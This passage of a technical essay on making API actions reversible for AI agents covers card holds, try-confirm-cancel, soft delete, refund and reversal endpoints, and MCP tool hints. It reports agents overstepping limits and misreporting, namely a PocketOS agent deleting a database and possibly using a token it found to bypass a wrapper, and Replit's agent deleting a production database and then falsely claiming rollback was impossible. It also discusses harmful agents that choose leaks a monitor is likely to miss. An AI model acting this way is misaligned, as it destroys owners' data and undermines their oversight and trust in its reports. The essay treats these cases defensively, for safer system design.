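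In Stripe's *Place a hold on a payment method*, a merchant requests a hold by setting the capture method to manual. If the customer with the $1,200 subscription renewal moves to a $900 plan before capture, the agent captures $900 and Stripe automatically releases the other $300. The agent doesn't have to issue a refund, so it can't issue one twice by mistake. It does have to get the amount right, because most payments allow only one capture and it can't capture the $300 later. Mollie's *Place a hold for a payment* recommends holds to merchants who aren't yet sure they can deliver, because holds reduce refund work and chargebacks, in which a bank takes a disputed payment back from the merchant.

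Card networks limit how long a hold lasts. The usual limit is seven days for online payments that a customer starts. For payments a merchant starts, such as most subscription renewals, Visa allows four days and 18 hours. If the merchant doesn't capture the payment in time, the hold lapses and the merchant doesn't get paid. Some payment methods, including the Dutch system iDEAL, don't support holds. Others offer holds but still charge the customer at authorization. Afterpay, for example, collects the first instalment then and refunds it if the merchant never captures the payment.

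Stripe is also testing a version that automatically captures the money after a set delay, such as three days, unless the merchant cancels first. This looks like the most practical option for a business whose agents make many routine charges, because nobody has to approve each one and the merchant can cancel a bad one during the delay without issuing a refund. It only works if the merchant also waits before shipping.

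Merchants should check that their settings apply to purchases made by agents. The *Authorize and Capture Guide* for WooCommerce, a widely used software package for online shops, warns that orders placed through agents can, depending on another setting, be captured automatically even when the shop has chosen to capture later.

### Try, confirm or cancel

Try-confirm-cancel extends the same idea to anything a provider can reserve. *Atomic Distributed Transactions* (Pardon and Pautasso, 2014) shows how to build it from ordinary web requests, with the example of a journey that has two flights on different airlines.

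1. The agent sends a POST request to each airline. Each reserves a seat and returns an address for the booking, with a time at which the reservation expires.
2. If both reservations succeed, the agent confirms each one with a PUT request to its address, and the airlines charge the customer.
3. If the second flight is full, the agent cancels the first reservation with a DELETE request.
4. If the agent crashes or forgets, each airline cancels by itself when the time runs out.

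The confirmations are idempotent, so the agent can resend one if the acknowledgement is lost. A confirmation that arrives after the reservation has expired gets a "not found" error, which means the agent has no seat.

The pattern can fail when a confirmation succeeds at one airline but reaches the other too late. The customer then has half a journey and may have to pay a fee to cancel it. Pardon and Pautasso suggest abandoning the whole booking if any reservation is close to expiring, but they accept that a person must resolve the remaining cases. Oracle's *Try-Confirm/Cancel Transaction Protocol* describes a current product that still uses the same three kinds of request.

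Every provider involved has to offer reservations, however. An agent can't add a "try" step to an airline that only sells tickets.

### Can a wrapper add the undo from outside?

miclchen's blog post *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?* proposes putting a program between the agent and every service it uses, rather than waiting for providers to act. The program would translate risky calls into safer ones. A request to send an e-mail would create a draft, and a request to delete a file would move it to the trash.

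The program would let reads through immediately. It would queue changes that it can stage, such as internal messages and calendar events, for a person or another AI to approve in batches. Irreversible actions, such as purchases or messages to outsiders, would each require explicit approval.

In miclchen's example, an hour's work by a recruiting agent leaves 17 actions in the queue: eight replies to candidates, three interviews, five status changes and a message to the hiring manager. The post's estimate of three to five minutes to review them is a guess, and probably optimistic. It also estimates two to five minutes for 20 routine actions, or six to 15 seconds each. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw one at a time, and a harmful action may be even easier to miss in a batch of harmless ones. But Claude Code users reject whole plans far more often than single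 requests, so a well-designed batch might get more attention. Nobody has tested how carefully people review batches in this wrapper.

The wrapper works best when the service already has a feature it can translate a call into, such as drafts in Gmail, tentative events in Google Calendar or scheduled messages in Slack. A customer database such as Salesforce may have no equivalent, so the wrapper has to store the proposed change itself and apply it after approval. As miclchen concedes, this is a separate engineering project for every service.

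On its own, a wrapper can only hold a call back. Once it passes the call on, any undo depends on the provider. Before Railway changed its API, a wrapper could have blocked the PocketOS deletion or copied the database first, but it could not have moved the volume to trash, because the API had no trash feature.

The agent can also go around the wrapper, as the PocketOS agent might have done with the token it found in a file. Preventing this takes permissions that only the provider can define. According to Google, for example, one Gmail permission lets a program read, write and send e-mail but not delete it permanently, so a company can make its agent use the trash. No permission limits a program to writing drafts, because the one for managing drafts also allows sending them. A wrapper can restrict its agent to writing drafts, but an agent that obtains the wrapper's token can send any e-mail.

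Translating calls also causes a problem if the agent doesn't know about it. An agent that has been told its e-mail was sent may send a follow-up referring to it, and the recipient may get the follow-up first. The provider can avoid this by telling the agent that the action is pending, but the agent then has to plan around an action that may never happen.

miclchen also considers agents that cause harm on purpose. If a monitor catches a share *p* of harmful actions, and a share *r* of actions are reversible, the share that does lasting damage might seem to be (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*). With *p* at 90% and *r* at 80%, that would be 2%. The multiplication is only valid if the two safeguards fail independently, and they probably don't. A subtle leak of information is hard for a monitor to spot and also impossible to reverse, and an agent that wanted to do harm would choose exactly that kind of action.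 The wrapper is much better suited to honest mistakes.

### What the delay costs

Deleted data takes up storage until the recovery window ends, so a longer window requires more space. A company that steadily deletes one terabyte a day stores an extra seven terabytes with a seven-day window and 90 with a 90-day window. Google Cloud's *Introducing Cloud Storage soft delete* states that customers pay the full rate for this extra storage.

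Keeping deleted data adds little to the bill for ordinary documents, which people rarely delete, but for temporary files it can cost more than storing the live data. Google Cloud advises customers to store such files separately, with soft delete turned off. Instaclustr, which runs databases for other companies, disabled soft delete on the storage it manages, partly because its own backups already allowed seven days for recovery.

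Delay affects users much more for some actions than for others. With soft delete, users don't have to wait, because the file disappears from their folder at once and only its permanent deletion is delayed. But a draft reply to an urgent question may sit unread while the customer gets angry. A faster process for urgent tasks would help, but someone has to decide which tasks are urgent, and it is risky to leave that decision to the agent whose work needs checking.

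Reservations burden third parties. Nobody else can buy a seat while an agent is holding it, and a card hold ties up a customer's money or credit. Expiry times limit how long this lasts. Pardon and Pautasso mention that a provider could also charge for a longer hold, which would discourage agents from reserving several flights while they compare prices.

Soft delete can cause problems for software that assumes deletion is immediate. Many companies manage their servers with tools that read a description of what should exist and create or delete things to match it. Soft delete interferes when such a tool deletes an item and recreates it under the same identifier, and Google acknowledges that these tools work less well with it. Restoring can also be dangerous. When Google introduced soft delete for Cloud Storage, staff at the backup company Veeam discussed it on the company's forum. Their thread,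 *Google Bucket Soft Delete Mar '24* (Fabian and Eremin), includes a warning that using it to restore old versions of Veeam's backup files would cause data loss.

These reasons justify letting customers turn off undo for particular data, but not leaving it off by default. A customer who needs immediate deletion will soon notice that it isn't happening, whereas one who needs an undo typically finds out too late that it was off. Google Cloud enabled soft delete by default for much the same reason, calling accidental deletions "all too common".

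### Personal data that has to go

The GDPR, the European data protection law, gives people a right in many situations to have their personal data erased "without undue delay". A soft-deleted record still exists, so hiding it probably doesn't complete the erasure. The provider therefore needs to determine how long it may keep the record recoverable.

The law is not yet clear on how quickly organizations must erase data from backups. The European Data Protection Board's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) collects the findings of 32 data protection authorities, based on answers from 764 organizations. Half of the responding authorities had concerns about how organizations erase data from backups. Many organizations had no procedure for it and waited for the backups to expire. The board says it may still issue guidance on what "without undue delay" means for backups.

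The EDPB describes favourably a practice that closely resembles soft delete. When a retention period ends, an organization's software moves all the data it holds on a person to a separate system that employees can't access, then erases it a month later. This suggests that a short hold may be acceptable if nobody can use the data in the meantime. A trash folder that other people can still open would be much harder to defend.

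Providers can reduce the conflict by keeping ordinary deletions recoverable and offering a permanent-delete call, with its own permission, for erasure requests. Cloud Storage has no such call for files it has already soft-deleted, so a customer who expects urgent requests would have to choose the seven-day minimum retention period or keep personal data somewhere without soft delete. The right to erasure also has exceptions. For example, a company may have to keep an invoice for tax purposes.

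If an agent damages a customer database and the company restores last week's copy, the data of everyone who asked for erasure since then comes back too. The European Data Protection Board expects organizations to keep track of erasure requests and apply them again to restored systems. A restore endpoint could reapply them automatically, but only if the provider stores the list of requests separately from the data it restores.

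### How long should the undo window be?

The right length depends on how late people notice mistakes, and the best evidence comes from before agents were common. Google's *Data Integrity* describes a study of 19 of the company's data recovery efforts, which found that the most common cause of data loss visible to users was bugs that deleted data or broke the links between records. In the hardest cases, people discovered the damage weeks or months after the faulty software was released. The study covered only failures serious enough to need a recovery effort, so it doesn't show how long a typical mistake goes unnoticed.

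Agents can fail in both ways. The PocketOS deletion was obvious by the next morning. A wrong change to a few hundred records could go unnoticed until somebody needs one of them, especially if the agent reports success, as Li's agents usually did after causing a duplicate. Nobody appears to have measured how long people take to notice agents' mistakes in real use. Providers could use their own logs to measure how long after a deletion customers ask for the data back, including those who ask too late.

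Until such figures exist, the working calendar is a reasonable guide. A 48-hour window like Railway's that opens on a Friday evening closes before anyone is back at work on Monday. Seven days covers a weekend but not a two-week holiday. Thirty days covers a monthly billing or reporting cycle, when many unnoticed mistakes come to light, and I think it is the better default for deleted data. Providers can also warn people before the window closes. If the API supplies a purge date for each item, a simple program can send the owner a weekly list of agent deletions that will soon become permanent.

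Payments and reservations need shorter undo windows than deletions because another party is waiting. Keeping a company's deleted spreadsheet recoverable for a month harms few people, but a merchant can't hold an order that long, and an airline can't keep a seat empty that long while the customer checks the agent's work. The window for payments and reservations may be only hours or days, so the owner has to review them before deletions.

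## What should a reversal endpoint do?

An agent needs a reversal endpoint when it is too late to cancel a draft or release a hold, such as after a payment has gone through or other people have started using a new record. The endpoint restores the earlier state or compensates for the action. Card refunds are a good model because payment companies already handle partial reversals, failed reversals and leftover fees, and document how they do it.

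### How a card refund works

A refund request identifies the payment it reverses. According to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*, a merchant's software sends the original payment's identifier, plus an amount if the refund is partial. It can refund the same payment several times, but never more in total than the customer paid. The money can only go back to the payment method the customer used, so an agent can't misdirect a refund by getting an account number wrong. The Dutch payment company Adyen also allows refunds to a specified card or bank account without reference to an earlier payment, but merchants need its approval first, according to Adyen's *Refund*.

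Each refund has its own identifier and status. Stripe's *The Refund object* lists five statuses: pending, requires action, succeeded, failed and canceled. If the merchant's balance is too low, Stripe keeps a card refund pending until there is enough money, but refunds to other payment methods fail. Some payment methods can't receive refunds, so Stripe e-mails the customer to ask for bank details and waits for a reply.

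When a merchant requests a refund, Adyen immediately replies "received" and sends the outcome later in a webhook, an automatic message from one company's server to another's. Even a webhook that reports success means only that Adyen has checked the refund and passed it to the card network, which can still reject it days later. At Stripe, a failed refund can take up to 30 days to come back. The agent that made the refund has probably finished its task by then, so the provider has to notify a program or person that will still be there.

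Merchants usually don't get the processing fee back when they refund a payment. In the sample record in PayPal's *Show captured payment details*, the merchant pays a $3.98 fee on a $100 payment. Stripe doesn't return its processing fee after a refund. PayPal's *RefundTransaction API Operation (NVP)* describes the same rule for an older interface, although PayPal's current refund records include a field for any fee it returns.

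Stripe can sometimes process a refund made shortly after the charge as what it calls a reversal, which removes the charge from the customer's statement instead of adding a separate credit. Stripe says it withholds no fees for reversals. The same call can therefore result in either something close to restoration or a compensation, and the merchant's software has to check the refund record afterwards to determine which occurred.

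### A $200 order, refunded in two steps

Suppose a shop sells three items for $200 and pays a $7.50 fee. One item turns out to be out of stock, so the shop's agent refunds its $50 price. The next day the customer cancels the rest of the order, and the agent refunds the remaining $150.

| Event | Refunded so far | Still refundable | What the shop has from the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer pays $200 | $0 | $200 | $192.50 |
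| The agent refunds $50 | $50 | $150 | $142.50 |
| The agent refunds $150 | $200 | $0 | −$7.50 |

The customer gets everything back, and the shop is $7.50 worse off than if the order had never existed.

If the agent forgets the first refund and asks for $200 when the customer cancels, the provider refuses. Adyen gives the reason as "Already partially refunded, new requested refund amount too high". But the limit doesn't catch a $50 refund sent twice with different idempotency keys, because the $100 total is below it. The agent's later request for $150 fails because only $100 is left.

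An agent can avoid that failure by checking how much is left to refund before choosing an amount. PayPal's *Show refund details* describes a running total of the amount refunded in each refund record, which would be $50 after refunds of $20 and $30 on a $100 purchase. In the shop's case, an agent that checked would refund the remaining $100, and the earlier duplicate would do no lasting harm.

The customer's bank may also be unable to accept the $150, for example because the account has closed. The money then returns to the shop's balance. The shop still owes it to the customer, and Stripe leaves the shop to find another way to pay.

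A refund returns the money but doesn't stop the warehouse from shipping the goods. To cancel an order, the provider also has to stop the shipment, and should do so before sending the refund. If the parcel has already left, the cancellation is only partial until the customer sends the goods back.

### What the original call should return

An agent can reverse an action most reliably if the reply to the original call includes a handle for the reversal, the deadline for using it, and any effects that will remain afterward.

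The provider uses the handle to identify exactly which action to reverse. PayPal's payment records already contain something similar, a link labelled "refund" with the address to call. Without a handle, software on the agent's side has to guess how to reverse the action. The framework in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) looks up a compensating call for each tool and extracts its parameters from the original call's inputs and outputs. If it finds no such call, it treats the tool as having no side effects. This is wrong for a tool that sends e-mail, because the framework would act as if there were nothing to reverse when in fact the message can't be recalled.

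A handle also has to stay valid after later changes. *Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) describes an e-mail server on which administrators could undo their mistakes. The standard protocol for reading mail gives each message in a folder a number, and these numbers change whenever a message arrives or leaves. A log entry about deleting message 12 could therefore point to a different message after a repair. Brown and Patterson gave every message a permanent identifier, stored in its header.

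Duffel, which sells airline tickets through an API, supplies deadlines and expected residue. Duffel's *Orders* shows a flight order that includes the deadline for cancelling with a full refund, typically within 24 hours of paying, and the penalty for a refund after that. The expected residue therefore depends on when the customer cancels. Booking.com's *Cancellation policies* similarly describes hotel bookings that travellers can cancel for free until a deadline, and others where the hotel always charges something, such as the first night or half the price.

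Duffel also separates what the airline permits from what Duffel's API can do. An order may be refundable even though only Duffel's support staff or the airline can arrange the refund. A provider should therefore give out a handle only if software can use it, and otherwise tell the agent whom to contact.

An agent that never receives the reply has no handle, but it does have the idempotency key it sent, so the provider should accept that key instead. PayPal has an endpoint that cancels a payment by the PayPal-Request-Id of the original request, which suits an agent whose request timed out and that no longer wants the charge. If the original request could still arrive, the provider should also remember the cancelled key and reject the request if it does. Adyen has a separate reversal endpoint for merchants that don't know whether a payment is still a hold, so they don't have to choose between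 voiding the hold and refunding the money.

### The reversal call and its reply

The reversal call should include the handle and its own idempotency key. It may also need to specify how much to reverse, which version of the object the agent last saw, and how much residue the agent may accept.

The following is an illustration for the $200 order and doesn't show any real provider's API. The reply to the original order includes this:

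```
"order": "817",
"version": 1,
"reversal": {
  "handle": "rev_817",
  "deadline": "2026-12-31T12:00:00Z",
  "expected_result": "compensated",
  "expected_residue": ["7.50 USD fee"]
}
```

After the $50 refund, which changes the order to version 2, the agent cancels the rest:

```
POST /reversals
Idempotency-Key: "cancel-817-rest"

{
  "handle": "rev_817",
  "amount": "remaining",
  "expected_version": 2,
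  "max_residue": "8.00 USD"
}
```

The provider replies:

```
202 Accepted

{
  "reversal": "rvs_52",
  "result": "pending",
  "done": ["shipment cancelled"],
  "waiting": ["refund of 150.00 USD"],
  "residue": ["7.50 USD fee", "confirmation e-mail already sent"],
  "status_address": "/reversals/rvs_52",
  "reversible": false
}
```

Asking for "remaining" instead of $150 spares the agent the subtraction. Like a full refund, it is also harmless to repeat.

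The result should take one of five values:

| Result | Meaning | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Restored | The state is exactly what it was before the action | Continue |
| Compensated | A new action has offset the old one, and the reply lists the residue | Report the residue to its owner |
| Pending | The provider has accepted the reversal but not finished it | Check the status address, and not start another reversal |
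| Refused | The provider has changed nothing, and the reply gives the reason | Fix the cause if it can, or ask a person |
| Partly done | Some effects are reversed and others remain | Finish the listed remainder or hand it to a person |

The provider must be able to change a "compensated" result later. Stripe can move a refund from "succeeded" back to "requires action" when the customer's bank returns the money. An agent that receives this result should therefore record the reversal's identifier where the agent's owner can check it.

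The residue limit protects the owner from an expensive reversal that the agent did not foresee. Duffel's *Cancelling an Order* describes a two-call solution to the same problem. The caller first requests a quote, which gives the refund amount, where the money will go and when the quote expires, and then confirms it. Duffel rejects all but the most recent quote as stale. The second call adds some delay, but a quote can reveal details that a dollar limit would miss. For instance, some airlines return the full price as credit for future flights, which may be worthless to a customer who rarely flies.

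### When someone has changed the object since

A reversal that writes back an earlier state can destroy other people's work, as Waghmare and Sufi's file experiment showed. Similarly, if an agent lowers a price from $80 to $60 and a colleague then sets it to $65, a reversal that writes back $80 erases the colleague's change.

To keep a reversal from overwriting someone else's later change, providers usually use a version number that goes up with every change. The agent sends the number it last saw, and the provider refuses the reversal if the current number is higher. The provider has to check the number and make the reversal in a single database transaction, because otherwise someone could save another change between the two steps.

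A strict check also refuses many harmless reversals. If the colleague had only corrected the product's description, the provider could safely restore the price alone, much as a three-way merge does with text. It needs to refuse only if the price has changed again.

Some reversals don't need a version check. If an agent adds a $50 credit by mistake, removing it later gives the right balance even if the customer has received other credits since, provided the customer hasn't spent the money. This works because the removal and the other credits commute, which means they give the same result in either order. Brown and Patterson required every type of operation in their system to come with a test for commutativity. Refunds of a single payment also commute as long as their total stays within the limit, which helps explain why payment companies can manage with a cap on the total.

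After a refusal, an agent can easily get past the version check by reading the new version number and sending the reversal again, much as the small model in Trofimov and Novikov's pilot got past conflicts. The refusal should therefore include what changed and who changed it. If a person made the later change, the provider could also require that person or the owner to approve the reversal.

### When other objects depend on it

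If an agent creates a customer account by mistake, deleting it is simple until somebody places an order through it. After that, deletion would either remove the order too or leave it without a customer.

Refunding a customer on an online marketplace may not reverse every transfer linked to the payment. Stripe can collect a customer's payment for a marketplace, which then transfers most of it to the seller. For payments that work this way, a refund comes out of the marketplace's balance, and the seller keeps the money until the marketplace also reverses the transfer. An agent that knows only about refunds would leave the marketplace covering the seller's share of the refund.

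By default, the provider should refuse to reverse an action that other objects depend on, and list those objects in its reply. The agent can then remove them first, if it has permission, or ask their owners to. A cascade, which removes everything at once, is convenient but dangerous, as the PocketOS deletion showed. If a provider offers one, it should require the same permissions as deleting each object separately.

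The provider can also keep something in place for the dependent objects to refer to. For example, it could disable the mistaken customer account, which would block new orders but let the existing order keep its customer. Brown and Patterson did something similar for cases where a repair removed a mail folder that a user had later put messages in. Their system created a substitute in a folder called Lost&Found and gave it the old folder's permanent identifier, so later operations on the missing folder went to the substitute.

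### When people have already seen the result

Brown and Patterson's system is one of the most thorough attempts to undo something that people have already seen. It was meant for mistakes such as a badly configured spam filter, which an administrator might not notice for days. The system logged what email users did, such as reading or deleting a message. To undo the mistake, it restored all of the server's storage to an earlier snapshot. The administrator then corrected the filter, and the system replayed the log on the repaired server so that users kept the mail they had received and the changes they had made since the snapshot.

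Replaying the log could change a mailbox that someone had already read. If the corrected filter caught a message that a user had opened the day before, the message would vanish without explanation. To detect this, the system stored a hash of what it had shown each user and compared it with the result of the replay. If a message or folder that the user had seen was missing or altered, the system generally put an apology and an explanation in the mailbox. It ignored differences that nobody had seen, since most were benefits of the repair.

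People may also have acted on what they saw. A user might have deleted a message because of its contents, which the replay might now change. The design cancels such deletions, tells the user, and lets the user decide again, which creates a little work but loses nothing.

Senders outside the organization were harder to handle. When the server rejected a message, it normally sent a bounce, a notice that delivery had failed. If the administrator then fixed the fault that caused the rejection, the replay could deliver the message, but the sender might already have reacted to the bounce. Brown and Patterson therefore held the final bounce for about four hours. The sender immediately received a provisional notice saying that delivery had failed and that the server would keep trying. Once the final bounce had gone out, the system never delivered that message.

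Brown and Patterson measured the system's speed but did not test it on people. They expected users to accept changes that came with an explanation, as they do when a mail filter replaces a suspicious message with a notice. That expectation is reasonable for spam, but users may be less forgiving when they lose an important message. Brown and Patterson also did not try to recall e-mail that had already been sent out over the internet.

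An API provider can use the same approach on a smaller scale. It should record which e-mails and webhooks an action triggered. When someone reverses the action, the provider can cancel the messages that haven't gone out and send a correction only to the recipients of those that have. A webhook about a reversal should carry the identifier of the original event, so that the receiving program can find what it did in response.

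A reversal may also notify people. Stripe can e-mail a customer about a refund if the merchant has turned this on and the customer's address is on file. If the refund was a mistake, the e-mail leads the customer to expect money that the merchant wants to keep. Delaying these notices by a few minutes, so that the agent can check its work first, would prevent some of this confusion.

### When the reversal fails or was itself a mistake

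Retrying a failed reversal may not help. If the customer's bank account has closed, a second refund will also fail, and Adyen advises merchants to contact the customer before trying again. The reply should therefore give a machine-readable reason for the failure and indicate whether a retry could succeed. Stripe's reasons include a lost card, an expired card and too little money in the merchant's balance. The merchant can fix only the last of these, by adding funds and retrying.

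Someone may also have already reversed the action another way. A customer who disputes a payment can get the money back through the bank while the merchant is refunding it. Stripe warns that with direct debits, the customer may then receive the money twice. Adyen reduces the refundable balance by any amounts already refunded or taken back by banks, which prevents the double payment if the dispute comes first. If the dispute arrives while a refund is under way, Stripe recommends answering the dispute instead of refunding.

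A mistaken refund can be harder to undo than a mistaken charge. PayPal normally lets merchants refund a payment for 180 days, but warns that "Processed refunds cannot be cancelled", and it recommends an approval step for refunds above a chosen amount. Stripe lets merchants cancel some card refunds for a short time, but only through its dashboard. Otherwise the merchant has to charge the customer again, which the customer may well refuse.

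An unsure agent therefore shouldn't treat a reversal as a safe choice. Refunding the wrong customer's $200 may cost the shop the whole amount, while waiting an hour for a person to check does very little harm. The reply in the illustration shows whether the reversal can itself be undone, but the provider would do better to give this information before the agent commits, as Duffel does with the refund amount.

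A provider that controls all the data can make reversals reversible by saving the current state first. Brown and Patterson did this before returning the server to an earlier snapshot. On their storage hardware, the built-in restore took about eight seconds but destroyed every later snapshot. Their reversible version copied the old files forward instead, which took nearly ten minutes for a server with 10,000 users.

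### One endpoint per action, or one undo call for everything?

Most providers that offer reversal have a separate endpoint for each kind of action, which lets them write rules that fit the action. Stripe's *Cancel an order*, for instance, covers orders for carbon removal. In its sample, a customer has paid $5.67, including 17 cents in fees. If the customer cancels, Stripe returns $5.50, but if the organization that arranges the removal cancels, Stripe returns the full amount. A general undo call could apply this rule only if Stripe had written it into the call.

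Separate endpoints also make permissions easier to set. A shop can let an agent cancel unshipped orders but not issue refunds. But an agent has to learn a different call, with its own parameters and error messages, for every kind of action. A provider can also add a new action and forget to build its reversal, as Railway did when it gave its dashboard an undo that the API lacked.

*Asynchronous intrusion recovery for interconnected web services* (Chandra, Kim and Zeldovich, 2013) describes a general undo system called Aire. It is designed for recovering from attacks, but it can also reverse users' mistakes. Aire gives every request an identifier and keeps old versions of every database row. A caller can then ask the service to delete a past request or replace it with a corrected one, so the service doesn't need a separate reversal endpoint for each action. Two further operations add a request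 that should have happened earlier and correct a past reply.

To delete a request, Aire restores the earlier values of the rows that the request changed. It then finds the later requests that read or changed those rows and reruns them as if the deleted request had never happened. This keeps other people's later work, which a simple restore would erase.

The method worked in four attacks that the researchers constructed, and adapting each application took fewer than 100 lines of code on the server. But Chandra and colleagues report that Askbot, a program for question-and-answer websites, used 19% to 30% more processing power with Aire, which also needed 6 to 9 kilobytes of storage per request. At that rate, a service with a million requests a day would need another 6 to 9 gigabytes of storage daily.

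Rerunning history can also produce results nobody agreed to. If an agent wrongly lowered a price from $80 to $60 and ten customers bought the product, deleting the price change would recalculate their orders at $80. The database would be consistent, but the shop can't simply charge each customer another $20. Aire works best inside a service whose data has no commercial or legal consequences outside it, such as a wiki or a shared spreadsheet.

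Combining the two designs seems best for most providers. Every action would use the same reversal call, with the same fields and the same five results, while separate code behind it applied the rules for refunds, bookings or deleted files. Brown and Patterson's system had this structure. A general part handled logging, snapshots and replay, and each type of e-mail operation had its own functions for detecting and repairing inconsistencies.

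Their code came to about 25,000 lines, split roughly evenly between a general part and a part for e-mail, which took one person about two months. A second application could reuse the general part, but someone would still have to decide what counts as an acceptable result for each operation. The added delay ranged from 62 milliseconds for an empty mail delivery to 484 milliseconds for a typical session of reading mail, which few users would notice.

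A shared reversal call must still check permissions separately for each kind of action. Otherwise, a token an owner created to let an agent restore deleted files would also let the agent refund every payment the company received in the past 180 days.

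## How does an agent learn which call reverses which?

In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit, a service for building and hosting apps, deleted a production database belonging to Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. In posts that LatestLY reproduced, Lemkin wrote that Replit had said a rollback was impossible because the feature did not cover databases and every version was gone. The rollback turned out to work.

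Replit had documented the feature. According to a quick-start guide quoted by The Stack, a rollback returns an app and its database to an earlier checkpoint and discards everything done since. Lemkin would not have used this working feature if he had kept believing the agent. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, Replit spokesperson Patrick Purvis says that the agent hallucinated its answer and that the company now makes it search the documentation. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit also began separating development databases from production ones.

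An agent can most easily find the call that reverses another if the API's provider declares it. Otherwise a language model has to infer it from the tools' descriptions, or a program has to compute it from a formal model of what each call does.

### What MCP's hints declare

MCP lets a server attach four optional true-or-false hints to each tool. A post on the project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), gives their meanings and defaults:

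| Hint | What "true" means | Default | What a client may do if it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the confirmation |
| destructiveHint | The tool may delete or overwrite things, as opposed to only adding them | True | Show a warning first |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the call with the same arguments has no further effect | False | Retry after a failure |
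| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside entities, such as websites | True | Check the output for untrusted content |

A client should treat a tool without hints as destructive and unsafe to repeat, because those are the defaults. Many servers supply no hints, however, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

None of the hints indicates whether anyone can undo the call. The closest is destructiveHint, but a destructive call can be easy to reverse if, for example, it moves a file to a trash folder that keeps it for 30 days. A tool that e-mails a customer only adds a message, so its developer could reasonably set destructiveHint to false, even though nobody can take the message back. This helps explain why the hints often disagree with Waghmare and Sufi's reversibility labels.

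A server's hints can also be deliberately false. A tool marked read-only could delete the user's files, so MCP requires clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. When the project first discussed the hints, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it can't trust. The project left each client to decide how much weight to give the hints. In practice, most clients trust any server the user has chosen to install.

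### What a reversal declaration would have to contain

To reverse a call, an agent needs to know which call reverses it, what inputs that call takes, how long it stays available, what it costs and whose authority it requires. MCP's four hints don't provide any of this information.

In version 3.1 of OpenAPI, a widely used format for describing web APIs, the description of a reply can contain links. Each link names another operation and specifies which values from the reply to pass to it. A shop could link its "create order" call to "cancel order" and fill in the new order's number. An operation can also list the credentials it requires. But a link has no standard field for its purpose, so software can distinguish a link to the cancellation from a link to the invoice only by its name or free-text description. The provider has to invent fields for the link's purpose and for the deadline and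 cost of cancelling. OpenAPI allows these if their names begin with "x-", but other companies' software can't use them unless somebody programs it to.

Five proposed additions to MCP were open in March 2026, covering trust and sensitivity, governance and user experience, unsafe output, secrets, and trusted tools. Several are meant to help clients recognize when an attacker could trick an agent into leaking private data. None of the five has reversal in its title, but a separate proposal would add a field that names a compensating tool.

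According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the MCP version of 28 July 2026 removes sessions, so a server that needs to connect one call to another now issues a handle, which the agent passes back as an ordinary argument. A reversal handle would fit this design well, because a different program could use it after the original agent had stopped.

Providers can specify which call reverses a tool's action without waiting for the standard to change, by using _meta, a field in MCP tools for additional information. Model Context Protocol recommends trying out an idea there before proposing it formally. Ordinary clients ignore entries they don't recognize, so this works best where one company runs both the agent and the server.

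The project asks what a client would do differently because of each proposed hint. With a reversal field, a client could show an undo button until the deadline, or stop asking for confirmation of calls it knows how to reverse. But a fixed tool description can't give the deadline for a particular purchase, since one airline ticket may be refundable until tomorrow and another not at all. An interest group with members from Microsoft, OpenAI, AWS, Cloudflare and Anthropic is considering whether servers should also be able to attach hints to replies, which would solve this problem.

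*NaSh* (2025), which describes a command line that accepts instructions in ordinary language, proposes a similar arrangement for APIs in general. Developers would write an undo routine alongside each call, although some calls could be undone only for a limited time or not at all. Every reply would include an "undo context" with the time limit and the information needed to start the undo. A service that calls other services would combine their contexts and pass on the earliest deadline. If a travel site books a flight with a 24-hour cancellation window and a hotel room with a six-hour one, the customer has six hours to undo the whole trip.

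### Letting the model work it out

Without a declaration of which call reverses which, a language model has to match calls by their names and descriptions. This is easy for a pair such as "add label" and "remove label", but many pairs are misleading. For example, the "start" call for a virtual machine, a simulated computer that a cloud company rents out, may not fully reverse the "stop" call. The machine may come back with a different internet address, and programs that relied on the old one will no longer find it.

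A model can also overlook an undo that exists, as Replit's agent did, or overestimate how much of an action can be undone, as often happened in Waghmare and Sufi's AI-assisted drafts. Searching the documentation helps only if it is accurate. Railway's instructions still described deletion as permanent after the company introduced its 48-hour hold.

Some systems have the model write the reversals in advance. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes one called SagaLLM, which generates compensating actions when it plans a workflow and runs them in reverse order if something fails. This lets people read the reversals before anyone needs them, but the model can still misunderstand a tool.

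Avinash Rajeev of the consulting firm PwC told IT Brew that companies should leave critical tasks, such as updating a database, to ordinary scripts. A script can write an "undo file" containing the original state or the exact inverse operation. The agent then doesn't have to guess the inverse, but a programmer has to work it out when writing the script.

### What reversible means in planning

Planning is a branch of AI that searches for a sequence of actions leading from one state to another. It offers an exact definition of an undo. A state *s* is the set of facts that are true at a given moment. An action *a* has a list of facts that must be true before anyone can use it, a list add(*a*) of facts that it makes true, and a list del(*a*) of facts that it makes false. Using it in state *s* produces the state

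*s′* = (*s* ∪ add(*a*)) \ del(*a*)

*Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning* (Daum, Torralba and colleagues) defines an action that changes state *s* to *s′* as undoable in *s* if some sequence of available actions leads from *s′* back to exactly *s*. The action is undoable in general if it is undoable in every reachable state where it can be used.

The undo may take several steps. In one of Daum and colleagues' examples, a plane uses fuel when it flies between two cities. Flying back returns the plane but leaves less fuel in the tank, so the undo is to refuel, fly back and refuel again. The steps can also depend on the starting state. A satellite's instrument loses its calibration when it is switched off and on again. To undo the switch-off, the satellite has to turn to a calibration target and then back to wherever it was pointing.

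Daum and colleagues also define a weaker property called rectifiability, which requires every fact that was true before the action to be true again but allows extra ones. This is enough in planning problems where extra facts do no harm, but in a cloud account an extra fact may mean a server that the customer pays for by the hour.

### Searching for an undo in Amazon's cloud

*Automatic Undo for Cloud Management via AI Planning* (Weber, Wada and colleagues, 2012) describes a system that used a planner to undo changes in Amazon Web Services (AWS). The system needed only a formal description of what each API operation requires and changes, with no help from Amazon.

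1. The administrator sets a checkpoint, and the system records which machines, disks and addresses exist and how they connect.
2. The administrator, or a script, makes changes through a wrapper around the API. When someone deletes something, the wrapper only marks it as deleted.
3. To roll back, the system gives the planner the current state as its start and the checkpoint as its goal. The planner searches for a sequence of operations that connects them, and the system runs that sequence as a script.
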